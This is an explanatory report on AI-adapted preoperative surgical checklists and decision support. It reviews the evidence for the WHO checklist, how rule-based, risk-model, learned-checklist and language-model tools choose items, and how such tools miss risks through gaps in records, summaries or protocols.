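# Errors in AI-Adapted Preoperative Checklists and Decision Support, and Why Clinicians Follow Them

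## What does a preoperative checklist do, and what changes when software adapts it?

A surgical safety checklist is a short set of questions that an operating team answers aloud at set points in an operation. It is meant to stop people forgetting basic precautions and to make sure that the surgeon, the anesthetist and the nurses know each other's concerns. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the best-known version in 2008. A hospital that uses it asks the same questions for every patient.

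Software can read a patient's record, estimate which dangers apply and assemble a list, a warning or a plan for that person. This could reduce irrelevant questions and perhaps identify a danger that a busy team would have overlooked. But the software can also omit a real danger or show one that does not exist, and clinicians may go along with either mistake. How much that matters depends partly on what the fixed list was achieving.

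### Nineteen items, three pauses

The WHO list has 19 items, spread over three pauses that teams call sign-in, time-out and sign-out.

| Pause | Who takes part | What the team confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, before anesthesia | At least the nurse and the anesthetist | Identity, site, procedure and consent; site marking; anesthesia machine and medication check; a working pulse oximeter (the clip that measures blood oxygen); known allergies; a difficult airway or a risk of inhaling stomach contents; a risk of losing more than 500 ml of blood |
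| Time-out, before incision | The whole team | Names and roles; patient, procedure and incision site; antibiotics within the last 60 minutes; the surgeon's, the anesthetist's and the nurses' concerns; essential imaging on display |
| Sign-out, before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, anesthetist and surgeon | Name of the procedure; instrument, sponge and needle counts; specimen labels; equipment problems; key concerns for recovery |

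WHO's implementation manual (2009) puts one person in charge of the checklist, often the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area. That person can stop the team from moving on until each step is complete. Every item has to lead to a specific action. If nobody has given the antibiotics, someone gives them before the incision. If the patient may lose more than half a liter of blood, the team puts in two large intravenous lines and checks that fluids or blood are available. The manual recommends that each pause cover five to nine items and take no more than a minute. Within those limits, an item that is irrelevant to the patient takes up room that another could use.

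A preoperative checklist is meant to catch forgotten steps and to get the team to talk, or, as Turley and Brindle (2026) put it in *Mining the Gap*, to encourage critical conversations. For example, surgeons do not reliably tell the anesthetist how much bleeding they expect, so the question comes up at sign-in and the surgeon answers it again at time-out. A nurse who ticks boxes alone at a screen might still notice a missing antibiotic, but the rest of the team would learn nothing from the check.

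In its manual, WHO encourages hospitals to reorder and reword the checklist, and to add checks for particular procedures, such as whether the right implant is in the room. It strongly discourages them from removing a safety step because local conditions make the step hard to carry out, and it tells them to keep the team briefings and debriefings.

### Does the fixed list work?

The study that made the checklist famous, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), covered eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. It followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study also tracked six basic safety measures, including an objective airway examination, timely antibiotics and a sponge count.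 The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

These effects are large, but the study's design leaves doubt about what caused them. It had no comparison group, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from other improvements at those hospitals in the same months, or from the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to perform better when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit changes over time, and their results held whether or not an observer was in the operating room. But the staff knew about the project either way, so that finding only partly rules out the Hawthorne effect.

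The results at individual hospitals are harder to explain than the averages. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics appropriately rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The drop in infections is large enough to account for the whole fall in complications there, which strongly suggests that the checklist caught a step staff had been forgetting. At another hospital, staff carried out all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after the study, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain that, since Haynes and colleagues required team introductions and briefings, but they could not measure how faithfully people held them. The Hawthorne effect or chance could also explain it.

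In July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible, but the data do not fit a reduction close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study.

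Part of the gap probably comes from differences in design, although both studies were before-and-after comparisons. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were day cases and a fifth were eye operations, whereas fewer than 10% of the patients in the earlier study went home the same day, so there was less harm to prevent in Ontario. Haynes and colleagues trained full-time data collectors to look for complications, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which are less precise. The earlier study also took place at eight pilot sites, each with a local investigator and the support of its management, whereas the Ontario study covered a whole province responding to a reporting rule.

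How teams used the list may explain the rest. Ontario's hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. Nearly all the hospitals ran an educational program, though the province required no formal team training. Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there fell steeply for patients whose teams completed the list (an odds ratio of 0.23) but did not fall for those whose teams completed only part of it (1.16). This difference is weak evidence that completing the list prevents deaths, because teams are more likely to cut it short in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger.

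Few randomized trials have tested the checklist, and they have problems. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, describes two. In India, researchers assigned 700 patients at one hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell with the checklist, but total complication rates did not. The staff also knew which patients were in which group, so habits could carry over from one group to the other. A Norwegian trial with 4,475 patients introduced the checklist into one specialty after another in random order. Total complications fell, but the analysis left out the 25.6% of operations in the checklist phase in which teams had not complied, even though those outcomes matter for judging the checklist. The checklist probably helps where teams had been skipping steps and then stop. Nobody has established by how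 much, and the 2009 figures are a poor guide to what an average hospital should expect.

### What teams tick and what they say

The electronic record can overstate how much of the checklist a surgical team says aloud. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video of 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen and compared it with what the nurse had entered in the record. According to the record, teams had completed 89% of the items, but on the video somebody voiced 47% of them at the right time. The record showed the airway check as done in 32 operations, and the team voiced it in 15. It showed the check for risk of major blood loss as done in 31, and the team voiced it in 2. Some unspoken checks had still been done, since staff had checked the pulse oximeter and the anesthesia machine silently.

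Copenhagen is not unusual. *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) found that in 7,243 operations at seven North American centers, teams held a time-out 98.4% of the time but often left many of its items undiscussed. A university hospital in Gondar, Ethiopia, reported 100% use, but *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room* (Melekie and Getahun, 2015) found that staff had used the list in 39.7% of operations. On the lists they used, they had ticked the airway item 69.6% of the time and the allergy item 38.4%. Even a complete list does not guarantee that equipment is present and working. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Younis, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) cites a hospital where a third of orthopedic operations ran into missing or faulty equipment although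 the team had filled in every item.

People skip checklist items partly because many do not seem to apply. In *Increasing Completion Rate and Benefits of Checklists*, Boillat, Grantcharov and Rivas (2019) interviewed 15 surgeons, who found the standard time-out list too generic. The researchers worked with surgeons to remove irrelevant items and add useful ones for particular abdominal operations, then showed the list one item at a time in smart glasses. Completion rose from an average of 76% to as much as 100%. Most of the gain seems to come from the display, which did not let surgeons skip ahead, rather than from the tailoring, because the glasses had already brought completion to 98% with a list that differed from the official one only in minor wording. The lists were tailored to the operation rather than the patient, and no AI was involved.

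Putting a checklist on a screen does not guarantee that teams will use it better. Turley and Brindle discuss a Belgian study of 212 blood-vessel procedures in which teams covered fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one. Observers saw no significant difference in how well the teams communicated.

### The assessment comes first

Most chances to reduce a patient's risk come before the patient reaches the operating room. Clinicians look for risks days or weeks earlier, at the preoperative assessment, where they take a history, examine the patient, order tests and decide which medicines to stop, such as blood thinners. At sign-in it is too late to stop a drug that needs days to clear from the body, so the team can only prepare for the consequences or postpone surgery.

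Much of sign-in is therefore a check on work that should already have happened. Some hospitals have extended checklists to cover that work. SURPASS, a Dutch system, runs from before the operation to discharge. After its introduction, complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to WHO's *Patient safety* page. People wrote those checklists, and software did not adapt them to individual patients.

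Most AI tools are used during the preoperative assessment, when there is a record to read and still time to act on a prediction. An error made at that stage becomes part of the surgical plan, and the fixed checklist is one of the last chances to catch it. That protection depends on the checklist being independent of the assessment. If the same software also uses the same record to choose the sign-in questions, one gap in the record can cause both the assessment and the checklist to miss a problem.

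### What adaptation alters

An adaptive checklist uses software to choose or change its items according to the patient's data. It is one kind of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, such as a risk score, an alert or a plan. Core items appear for every patient, while conditional items appear only when fixed rules, a statistical risk model or a language model applied to the patient's notes identifies them as relevant.

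One core item on the WHO checklist is the risk of a difficult airway, which means the anesthetist may struggle to place a breathing tube or keep oxygen flowing. The anesthetist has to assess the airway by an objective method, such as by looking into the patient's open mouth and grading the view on the Mallampati scale. If the grade is 3 or 4, emergency equipment must be within reach and a capable assistant must be in the room before anesthesia begins.

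Suppose a patient's record shows average weight, no airway trouble and one uneventful anesthetic ten years ago. An adaptive checklist may rate the airway risk as low and drop the question about it. Usually that will be right, and it will save a few seconds. But if the patient has since had radiotherapy to the neck at another hospital, and the record does not mention it, the team loses the question that would have prompted someone to check. This is a missed risk, a real danger that the tool fails to show. An invented risk is a danger that the tool shows but the patient does not have. For example, an old note about a throat abscess that healed years ago could produce a difficult-airway warning, and the team might call in a second anesthetist unnecessarily.

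The WHO checklist already allows for some differences between patients, since several items have a "not applicable" box, but the team ticks that box after raising the question. With an adaptive list, the software decides whether a question applies before anyone asks it. If a nurse skips the airway question on a fixed list, a colleague can notice the blank line, whereas a list from which software has removed the question looks complete.

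An adaptive checklist should be compared with the fixed list as teams actually use it. In Copenhagen, two-thirds of teams using a fixed list never voiced the airway question. An adaptive list that dropped the question for some patients and got teams to discuss it properly for the rest could work better. It could also work worse if the patients it skipped included those with airway problems nobody suspected.

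A wrong list does harm only if people follow it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when an anesthetist changes the anesthetic because of the false abscess warning without examining the patient. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when an anesthetist never looks at the irradiated neck because no airway question came up.

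## How does the software decide which items a patient gets?

Software can choose a patient's checklist items in four ways. It can apply rules that experts wrote, compare a predicted risk with a cut-off, or score the patient on a short checklist that an algorithm learned from past patients' data. It can also use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text, to draft a list or plan. The method determines which parts of the patient's record affect the result, how much of the reasoning a clinician can check, and whether the same patient gets the same list twice.

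One invented patient can serve as an example for all four tools. She is 70, with diabetes and kidney disease, and surgeons will remove part of her bowel in ten days. Six years ago an anesthetist had great trouble getting a breathing tube into her windpipe. Her record holds these facts in different forms, which affects what each tool can use.

| Fact about the patient | Where it sits in the record | Form |
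|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 | Registration data | Number |
| Diabetes, treated with dapagliflozin | Problem list and medication list | Codes |
| Chronic kidney disease | Problem list and blood tests | Code and numbers |
| Moderate anemia (hemoglobin 10.4 g/dl) | Blood tests | Number |
| Normal heart function (ejection fraction 60%) | Heart scan | Number |
| Difficult intubation | An anesthetist's letter, six years old | Free text |

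### Rules that experts write

Nan, Van Gorp and colleagues (2017), in *A meta-model for computer executable dynamic clinical safety checklists*, describe how a hospital can build a checklist out of rules. They installed a prototype, TraceBook, at a Dutch and a Chinese hospital, for patients having heart bypass surgery or a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. An item in TraceBook is either fixed text or the result of a rule. The item confirming that staff have taken blood samples for cross-matching is fixed, so it is a core item. The item about kidney disease is conditional, and its rule is short:

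IF renal insufficiency is true, THEN add the item "Renal insufficiency noticed".

If TraceBook covered bowel surgery, it would build the invented patient's list when a clinician started a task, such as the preoperative check. The software would open the checklist attached to that task, fetch her data and test each rule against them. Her problem list has a code for kidney disease, so the kidney disease condition would be true and the item would appear.

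A rule from the Chinese hospital adds a warning when the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, is below 50%. One patient there had an ejection fraction of 36%, and the warning showed the number in red. The invented patient's is 60%, so she gets no heart item, and her list doesn't show where it would have been.

A hospital could write a similar rule that shows the difficult-airway question only when the record has a code for a difficult airway. The patient's record has no such code because the anesthetist described the problem in a letter, so this rule would remove the question from her list.

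Besides adding and removing items, rules can trigger other rules and tick boxes. A diabetes rule, for example, could trigger a second rule that checks for dapagliflozin and adds a question about whether the patient has stopped taking it. In the Chinese hospital, the software uses the record to check off some items in advance and shows them in gray. This saves time, but the team then reads a statement instead of answering a question.

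Not every digital checklist adapts its items to the patient. SURPASS Digital, the computer version of the Dutch SURPASS checklists, has been in use since 2011. According to Nan and colleagues, it mainly streamlines the process by letting a clinician select a patient in the record, see which checklists are complete and open the next one. TraceBook also sends each checklist to the person responsible for that step and changes the items to suit the patient.

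Clinicians can inspect a rule-based checklist more fully than any other kind if they can read the rules. The Dutch hospital used an editor that draws each rule as a flowchart, and trained clinicians could change the rules themselves. In the Chinese hospital, technical staff wrote the rules as text and confirmed them with clinical experts. Many earlier systems kept the rules in program code. Nan and colleagues criticize this because the clinicians who know whether a rule is right cannot read it.

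The software gives a patient the same list every time unless her data or the rules change, and both do change. The two hospitals kept updating their checklists after installing them, so a patient's list from March may differ from her list in June even if her data have not changed.

### A predicted risk and a cut-off

A rule treats kidney disease as either present or absent. A risk model combines many facts into one probability, *p*, that something will happen to the patient, such as a stay in intensive care. The software can then show an item whenever *p* reaches a cut-off the hospital has chosen.

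The cut-off reflects a judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose a hospital thinks that failing to warn about a patient who will need intensive care is nine times as bad as giving a needless warning. If *p* is the patient's predicted probability of needing intensive care, the warning is worth showing when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 10%. If the hospital thinks a missed case is thirty times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 3%. A patient with a predicted risk of 5% would then get the warning under the second policy but not the first.

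Singapore General Hospital has used a tool of this kind, CARES-ML, for all its surgery since June 2023. It grew out of CARES, a points score that can be added up by hand, and the simpler score shows how a record becomes a risk level. The invented patient gets 7 points for her age, 5 for the type of operation, 5 for moderate anemia and 7 for her physical status class, an anesthetist's grade for overall fitness. If nothing else in her record adds points, her total is 24. Scores from 21 to 30 form the "moderate–high" band, with a 1.9% risk of death within 30 days and a 4.9% risk of more than a day in intensive care. The advice for that band is to look for problems that doctors can treat before surgery, arrange closer monitoring and plan for a possible intensive care bed. If treatment brings her hemoglobin back to normal, her score falls to 19 and she drops to the next band down, where the risks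 are 0.2% and 0.9%.

This score gives no separate points for diabetes or kidney disease, which count only through the fitness grade, and no points at all for the difficult intubation. CARES estimates the risk of death and of intensive care, so even a perfect version would not show whether the team should prepare for a difficult airway. To have a model choose the airway item, a hospital would need one trained to predict airway trouble.

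CARES-ML replaces the points with machine learning. It uses the patient's medical history, physical status class and test results, according to Singapore General Hospital's *SGH deploys prediction-based AI tool to better assess patient’s surgery risk* (2023). Ang's *Singapore General Hospital assesses patients’ surgery risk using predictive AI* reports that the hospital refined and validated the tool on almost 100,000 of its own surgical patients from 2015 to 2022. The tool produces a report with a risk score. Tundra Space's *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care*, a copy of a trial's registry entry, says the score goes into the pre-anesthesia form in the electronic record. Because CARES-ML produces a score rather than a checklist, its conditional items are the steps that clinicians take for patients at a given risk level.

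*AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks* (Goh, 2023) describes how staff use the score. The surgeon and anesthetist assess the patient about ten days before the operation. Low-risk patients can usually go ahead. For the rest, the team looks for treatable problems such as anemia. For those at higher risk, the team may consider less invasive surgery, or postpone the operation if there is no intensive care bed. Staff run the tool again just before surgery with the latest results.

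The hospital's accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Goh quotes 90% for intensive care and 83–86% for death within 30 days. Only about 0.6% of the hospital's surgical patients in an earlier period died within 30 days, so a tool that predicted survival for everyone would have been right more than 99% of the time. The published figures probably measure how well the tool ranks patients by risk, which is more useful but does not show how often a warning is correct.

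Clinicians can see less of the reasoning in such a model than in a list of rules. OR Manager describes a study at the hospital that compared the old CARES score with several machine-learning methods, including random forests and gradient boosting. Both combine the outputs of many small decision trees, and nobody could follow the calculations at the bedside. However, CARES-ML flags the factors that raise a patient's risk, such as body mass index and the type of anesthesia, according to The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps SGH predict risk of complications after surgery* (2023). Doctors can change the risk level, but only within a set range around the prediction.

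A list of contributing factors can mislead. *Enabling personalized perioperative risk prediction by using a machine-learning model* (2023) describes a model, trained on 66,846 patients, that uses 201 pieces of preoperative data and diagrams each patient's risk factors. The most informative input was whether someone had ordered red blood cells for the operation, which partly reflects a clinician's worry about the patient. If the invented patient's surgeon has not yet ordered blood, the model may rate her risk lower than it would after the order, even though her condition is the same.

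A fixed model gives the same probability for the same data, but the data keep changing as surgery approaches. The model may change too. Hairil Rizal, a senior anesthesiologist at the hospital, told Goh that CARES-ML keeps learning as new data come in. A tool may also behave differently at another hospital. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* (2026) cites a review of 103 machine-learning tools for surgical care, of which 75% had been validated at only one center and 13% on outside data.

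### Checklists learned from past patients

A checklist learned from data can still be short enough to fit on a card. In *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021) use a computer to search for the best short checklist of yes-or-no items. The finished checklist counts every item equally and flags a patient if at least *M* of its *N* items are true.

To write this as a formula, let *x*ⱼ be 1 if item *j* is true of the patient and 0 if it is not. Let λⱼ be 1 if the checklist includes item *j* and 0 if it leaves it out. With *d* candidate items, the checklist flags the patient when

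λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + … + λ_d*x*_d ≥ *M*.

The computer has to choose the λs and *M*. It does this by solving an integer program, an optimization problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. The quantity to minimize is

(missed patients) + *W* × (false alarms) + ε₁*N* + ε₂*M*.

*W* sets how much a false alarm counts relative to a missed patient. The two ε terms are so small that they only break ties. Among equally accurate checklists, the program picks the one with the fewest items and, if those also tie, the one with the lowest threshold, because a user can stop as soon as *M* boxes are ticked.

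The program counts mistakes with a marker, *z*, for each past patient. The constraints force *z* to 1 if the patient had the outcome but would have had fewer than *M* ticks, or did not have the outcome but would have had *M* or more.

In a small made-up example of the search, six past patients had bowel surgery, and three of them had a serious complication. There are four candidate items.

| Past patient | Aged 70 or over | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Smoker | Complication |
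|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Four items allow 32 checklists, counting every combination of items and threshold. "Flag if at least 2 of these 3 are true: aged 70 or over, diabetes, kidney disease" classifies all six patients correctly. Each of the other 31 makes at least two mistakes. For instance, adding smoking while keeping the threshold at 2 falsely flags patients 4 and 6. The invented patient has all three characteristics on the first checklist, so it flags her.

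With 50 candidate items there would be about 28 quadrillion possible checklists, too many to test one by one. The solver rules out whole groups at once, and if it runs out of time, it reports how much better a checklist could be than the best one it has found. For a heart disease dataset, Zhang and colleagues found a checklist that was wrong for 13.6% of the training patients, but the solver had not ruled out one that was wrong for only 6.2%. Developers can use this gap to judge whether a disappointing checklist is the best the data allow or whether a longer search might be worthwhile.

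Hospitals can also have the search limit the number of items, the share of missed patients, or the difference in false-alarm rates between men and women. In one test, the researchers shortened a 20-question screening form for post-traumatic stress disorder to eight questions and flagged patients who answered yes to at least four. They capped missed cases at 5% in the training data, but the short form missed 6.3% of cases among new patients.

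A checklist's simplicity sometimes makes it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested checklists on seven medical prediction tasks, none of them about surgery, using data balanced so that guessing would be wrong half the time. When predicting readmission to the hospital within 30 days, the checklist was wrong for 33.9% of new patients and a standard statistical model for 33.0%. But when predicting deaths among intensive care patients with kidney failure, the checklist was wrong for 33.8% and a more complex model for 25.3%.

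A clinician can inspect everything in a finished checklist of this kind and apply it with a pencil. The same answers always give the same result. But the clinician cannot see why the software chose those items, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading them as causes of the outcome. In the invented example, the software left out smoking because of six particular patients, which does not mean that smoking is harmless.

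These checklists also serve a different purpose from the WHO list. Everyone answers the same questions, and the result is a prediction rather than a set of precautions. To adapt a surgical checklist, a hospital would have to link the flag to an action, such as adding a check for an available intensive care bed.

*Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming* (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2024) extends the method by using neural networks to extract yes-or-no items from clinical notes, images and measurements over time. Such a method could in principle use the old letter about the patient's airway. But an item may now be a pattern that the network found, such as a note containing some words and not others, and Makhija and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning can be unclear. A nurse who can verify "kidney disease" may have no way to verify such a pattern.

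### Language models that draft the plan

An LLM can process the letter directly, so it can use a phrase such as "needed four attempts to intubate" without a code for a difficult airway. It also needs the hospital's own guidance, which developers supply in two main ways.

One method is retrieval. Ong, Obey and colleagues (2024) built a database for *SurgeryLLM* from heart surgery guidelines, normal ranges for blood tests and sample operation notes. Their software cuts these documents into overlapping chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the software finds the closest chunks and gives them to the LLM with the question. For three simulated heart patients, the system identified missing tests, flagged abnormal hemoglobin levels and recommended operations in line with the guidelines.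 Without retrieval, the same model mostly declined to answer or gave vague replies. The test shows that the model uses the passages it receives, but three simulated patients are too few to show how often it would receive the right ones.

The other way is to put all the guidance in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot set up this way at Singapore General Hospital with 35 local protocols. The protocols ran to more than 400 pages, and the chatbot platform accepted at most 45,000 words, so the team summarized them in 35,634 words.

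If a doctor asks a retrieval system how to prepare the invented patient, a 70-year-old with diabetes, for bowel surgery, the closest passages will probably be about diabetes and bowel surgery, and the airway guidance may never reach the model. When the prompt contains whole protocols, the model receives the airway guidance with every question, unless someone cut it while summarizing, but it can still fail to use it.

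To get a management plan from PEACH, the clinician pastes the relevant notes from the record into the chat window and asks for one. The model receives the notes along with the protocols and standing instructions to answer as an expert preoperative clinician. It usually writes the plan within 15 seconds, covering matters such as fasting, medicines and whether the patient needs cross-matched blood. The protocols include an instruction to stop dapagliflozin-type drugs for three days, so the invented patient's plan should include it too. If the clinician did not paste in the old letter, the model has no basis for mentioning her airway.

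A clinician can check much of such a draft against the patient's record. For example, Ke and colleagues reproduce a full answer about whether an 81-year-old dialysis patient needed to see a cardiologist. The answer is no, and the draft lists the heart tests that support this, adds precautions for the operation and names the two protocols it used. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, and the protocols often do not cover the question. Ke and colleagues recorded whether the guidelines contained the answer for 54 answers, and 27 of those were missing from the guidelines.

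The same patient does not always get the same draft, because an LLM can produce different text from identical input. Ke and colleagues put 80 questions from clinic staff to PEACH three times each. All three answers were correct for 75 of the questions, but a few of the wrong answers could have harmed a patient. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between runs was 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.61 to 0.78 between senior anesthetists. That comparison somewhat favors the software, because it sets one system's agreement with itself against agreement between different people. The repeat runs also used identical text, whereas two doctors in a clinic might paste in different parts of the record and get plans that differ more.

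Newer systems copy information from the patient's record themselves, so selection happens again at a different stage. *SURGENT* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for records too long to give to a model at once. The system drafts a plan to guide its search, then searches the record piece by piece.

SURGENT builds that plan in up to three rounds, starting from the patient's basic information. In each round an LLM suggests five possible next steps for every plan still in the running, and the system keeps the two plans with the highest scores. An LLM also does the scoring, out of a total of 1:

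- up to 0.30 for addressing the surgical task
- up to 0.25 for safety measures
- up to 0.20 for putting the steps in a sensible order
- up to 0.15 for being practical
- up to 0.10 for being brief

The scores make the choice look more transparent than it is. A clinician could see that one plan scored 0.22 for safety and another 0.19, but would still have to work out whether either plan had left out the patient's airway.

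Once SURGENT has the highest-scoring plan, several LLM components, each representing a hospital department, search the record for the entry most relevant to the current step of that plan. A laboratory component picks out the abnormal test results and, if there are many, keeps only those it ranks as most relevant. The invented patient's kidney disease and anemia could produce many abnormal results, and the component might leave some out. A later step checks the combined output for contradictions and gaps, and a clinician reviews and corrects the result.

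### A voice agent that fills in the list

Some tools that combine an LLM with a checklist do not adapt the list. Mail.ru reports that surgeons at the Priorov trauma and orthopedics center in Moscow have performed more than 1,300 operations with a voice agent that leads the team through the surgical checklist. The center started using the agent in one operating room in June 2025, had expanded to four by mid-2026, and plans to reach 22.

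Staff scan the patient's wristband to open the record and start the agent, which asks the questions aloud, clarifies the answers and enters them in the record. Before the agent was introduced, staff often filled in the checklist from memory after the operation. Medroa Inacio, Saltan and Denecke have designed a similar assistant, VoiceCheck, in Bern.

Mail.ru does not report that the Moscow agent predicts risks or chooses items for each patient. The invented patient would go through the same list as anyone else, and her old intubation would come up only if the team mentioned it at the airway question. Mail.ru gives no complication rates for the 1,300 operations, but it reports that answering all three parts by voice takes about six minutes, twice the three minutes allowed by WHO's limit of one minute per pause. The extra time may be worth it if it closes the gap between what teams tick and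 what they say, which the Copenhagen videos revealed, but only if people check before they answer.

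## How does an adapted checklist miss a real risk?

Suppose 10,000 patients come for surgery and 200 of them have a particular risk, such as an airway that will be hard to manage. A tool's sensitivity is the share of those 200 that it flags. At a sensitivity of 85%, the tool flags 170 and misses 30. These figures are invented for illustration.

The 30 misses can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A hospital that lowers its cut-off for warnings will catch some patients whose predicted risk was just below the old one, but it will still miss a patient whose record contains nothing about the danger.

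### Facts that never reach the tool

In *GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how missing records affect an AI's grading of patients at a hospital in New Taipei. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, grade the physical status of 600 surgical patients twice, once using only the hospital's own records and once adding data from Taiwan's national health insurance, which also covers care elsewhere. Nothing else changed. Anesthesiologists had put 39 of the 600 in class 1, meaning healthy. GPT-4o put 37 in that class with the insurance data and 140 without it. At least 101 of those 140 were patients whom the anesthesiologists had not graded as healthy.

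Most of the shift was from class 2, mild illness, to class 1, so few of these errors look serious. But a patient with a mild illness may take a drug that matters in surgery. If another clinic prescribed a blood thinner, a checklist built from the hospital's own record might have no question about stopping it. Asking the patient can reveal the prescription, but software may be worse at asking than people are. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* cites a study in which patients gave fewer details to AI agents than to people.

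Other facts are in the record but too vague to use. Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, had 17 language models read the free-text diagnosis lists of 200 patients at an orthopedic hospital in Zurich and calculate a standard score for how much serious illness each patient had. The researchers examined the two best models in detail and traced 22–32% of those models' disagreements with the experts to lists too incomplete for anyone to settle the score. Some lists gave kidney insufficiency without its stage, or diabetes without its treatment. Software reading such a list could pick up the invented patient's diabetes but not her dapagliflozin.

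Her difficult intubation is a different case, because the old letter describes it clearly and an LLM, unlike a rule, can use the letter. But adding free text does not always improve a prediction much. *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* (Chen, Ruan and Chen, 2025) used 24,491 surgical records to compare an LLM that read preoperative notes with older methods that used only structured data, such as ages and blood tests. For predicting death, the LLM had an F1 score of 0.47 and the best older method had 0.45. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who died), and a perfect score is 1. Death after surgery has many causes, and the notes may add little about most of them. An LLM should have a larger advantage with a letter about a failed intubation, because the letter states the danger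 directly.

### Facts that a summary leaves out

Hospitals now use LLMs to summarize long records, and information can also be lost at this step. The studies of these summaries come from outside surgery, but a preoperative tool that works from a summary would lack whatever the summary left out.

Ten emergency and primary care physicians in San Diego tried a summary tool built into the electronic record. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analyzed their comments on 147 summaries. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and false information five times. One false statement described a patient's severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as moderate. A preoperative checklist adapted from that summary could omit a warning that appears only for severe valve disease.

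Some of the gaps came from a technical limit that newer models have largely removed. The San Diego tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few thousand words at a time, so for one patient it could summarize just two notes. But the physicians also found that the tool left out information from notes it had processed in full.

A later model still omits important information. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 internal medicine admissions, used software to select ten possible omissions from each summary, and asked two clinicians to judge them. At least one clinician judged an average of 5.6 of the ten per admission to be clinically meaningful. Requiring only one clinician's agreement was a lenient standard, but the count also leaves out any omissions beyond the ten reviewed.

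Reported omission rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, though the individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that 6.8% of the LLM summaries at a Dutch hospital scored two or less out of five for completeness. Of those 20 summaries, five lacked medication details and four lacked the medical history. The Dutch figure covers only summaries with serious gaps, whereas the emergency study counted any summary with at least one omission.

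An omission is also harder to find than a false statement. A clinician who doubts a sentence in a summary can check it against the record, but to find an omission she has to read the record itself, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A protocol that named one drug

A tool can have every relevant fact about the patient and still miss a risk because the guidance it uses is too narrow. The clearest surgical example comes from PEACH, the Singapore chatbot.

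Ke and colleagues tested PEACH in a silent deployment, where a tool runs on real cases but clinicians decide without seeing its output. Five nurses and five junior doctors in the preoperative clinic made their decisions as usual, asking a senior doctor when they needed to, and only then put their questions to PEACH. They asked 80 questions, which the researchers later repeated twice, for 240 answers in all.

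PEACH got one question wrong all three times it was asked. The patient was a 69-year-old with diabetes, a weakened heart and severe obesity who took empagliflozin and was about to have cataract surgery. PEACH recommended stopping the drug one day before surgery, but the right answer was three days.

Empagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers blood sugar by making the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. In a fasting patient, these drugs can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Blood sugar may stay near normal during ketoacidosis, so staff who rely on the sugar level can miss the condition.

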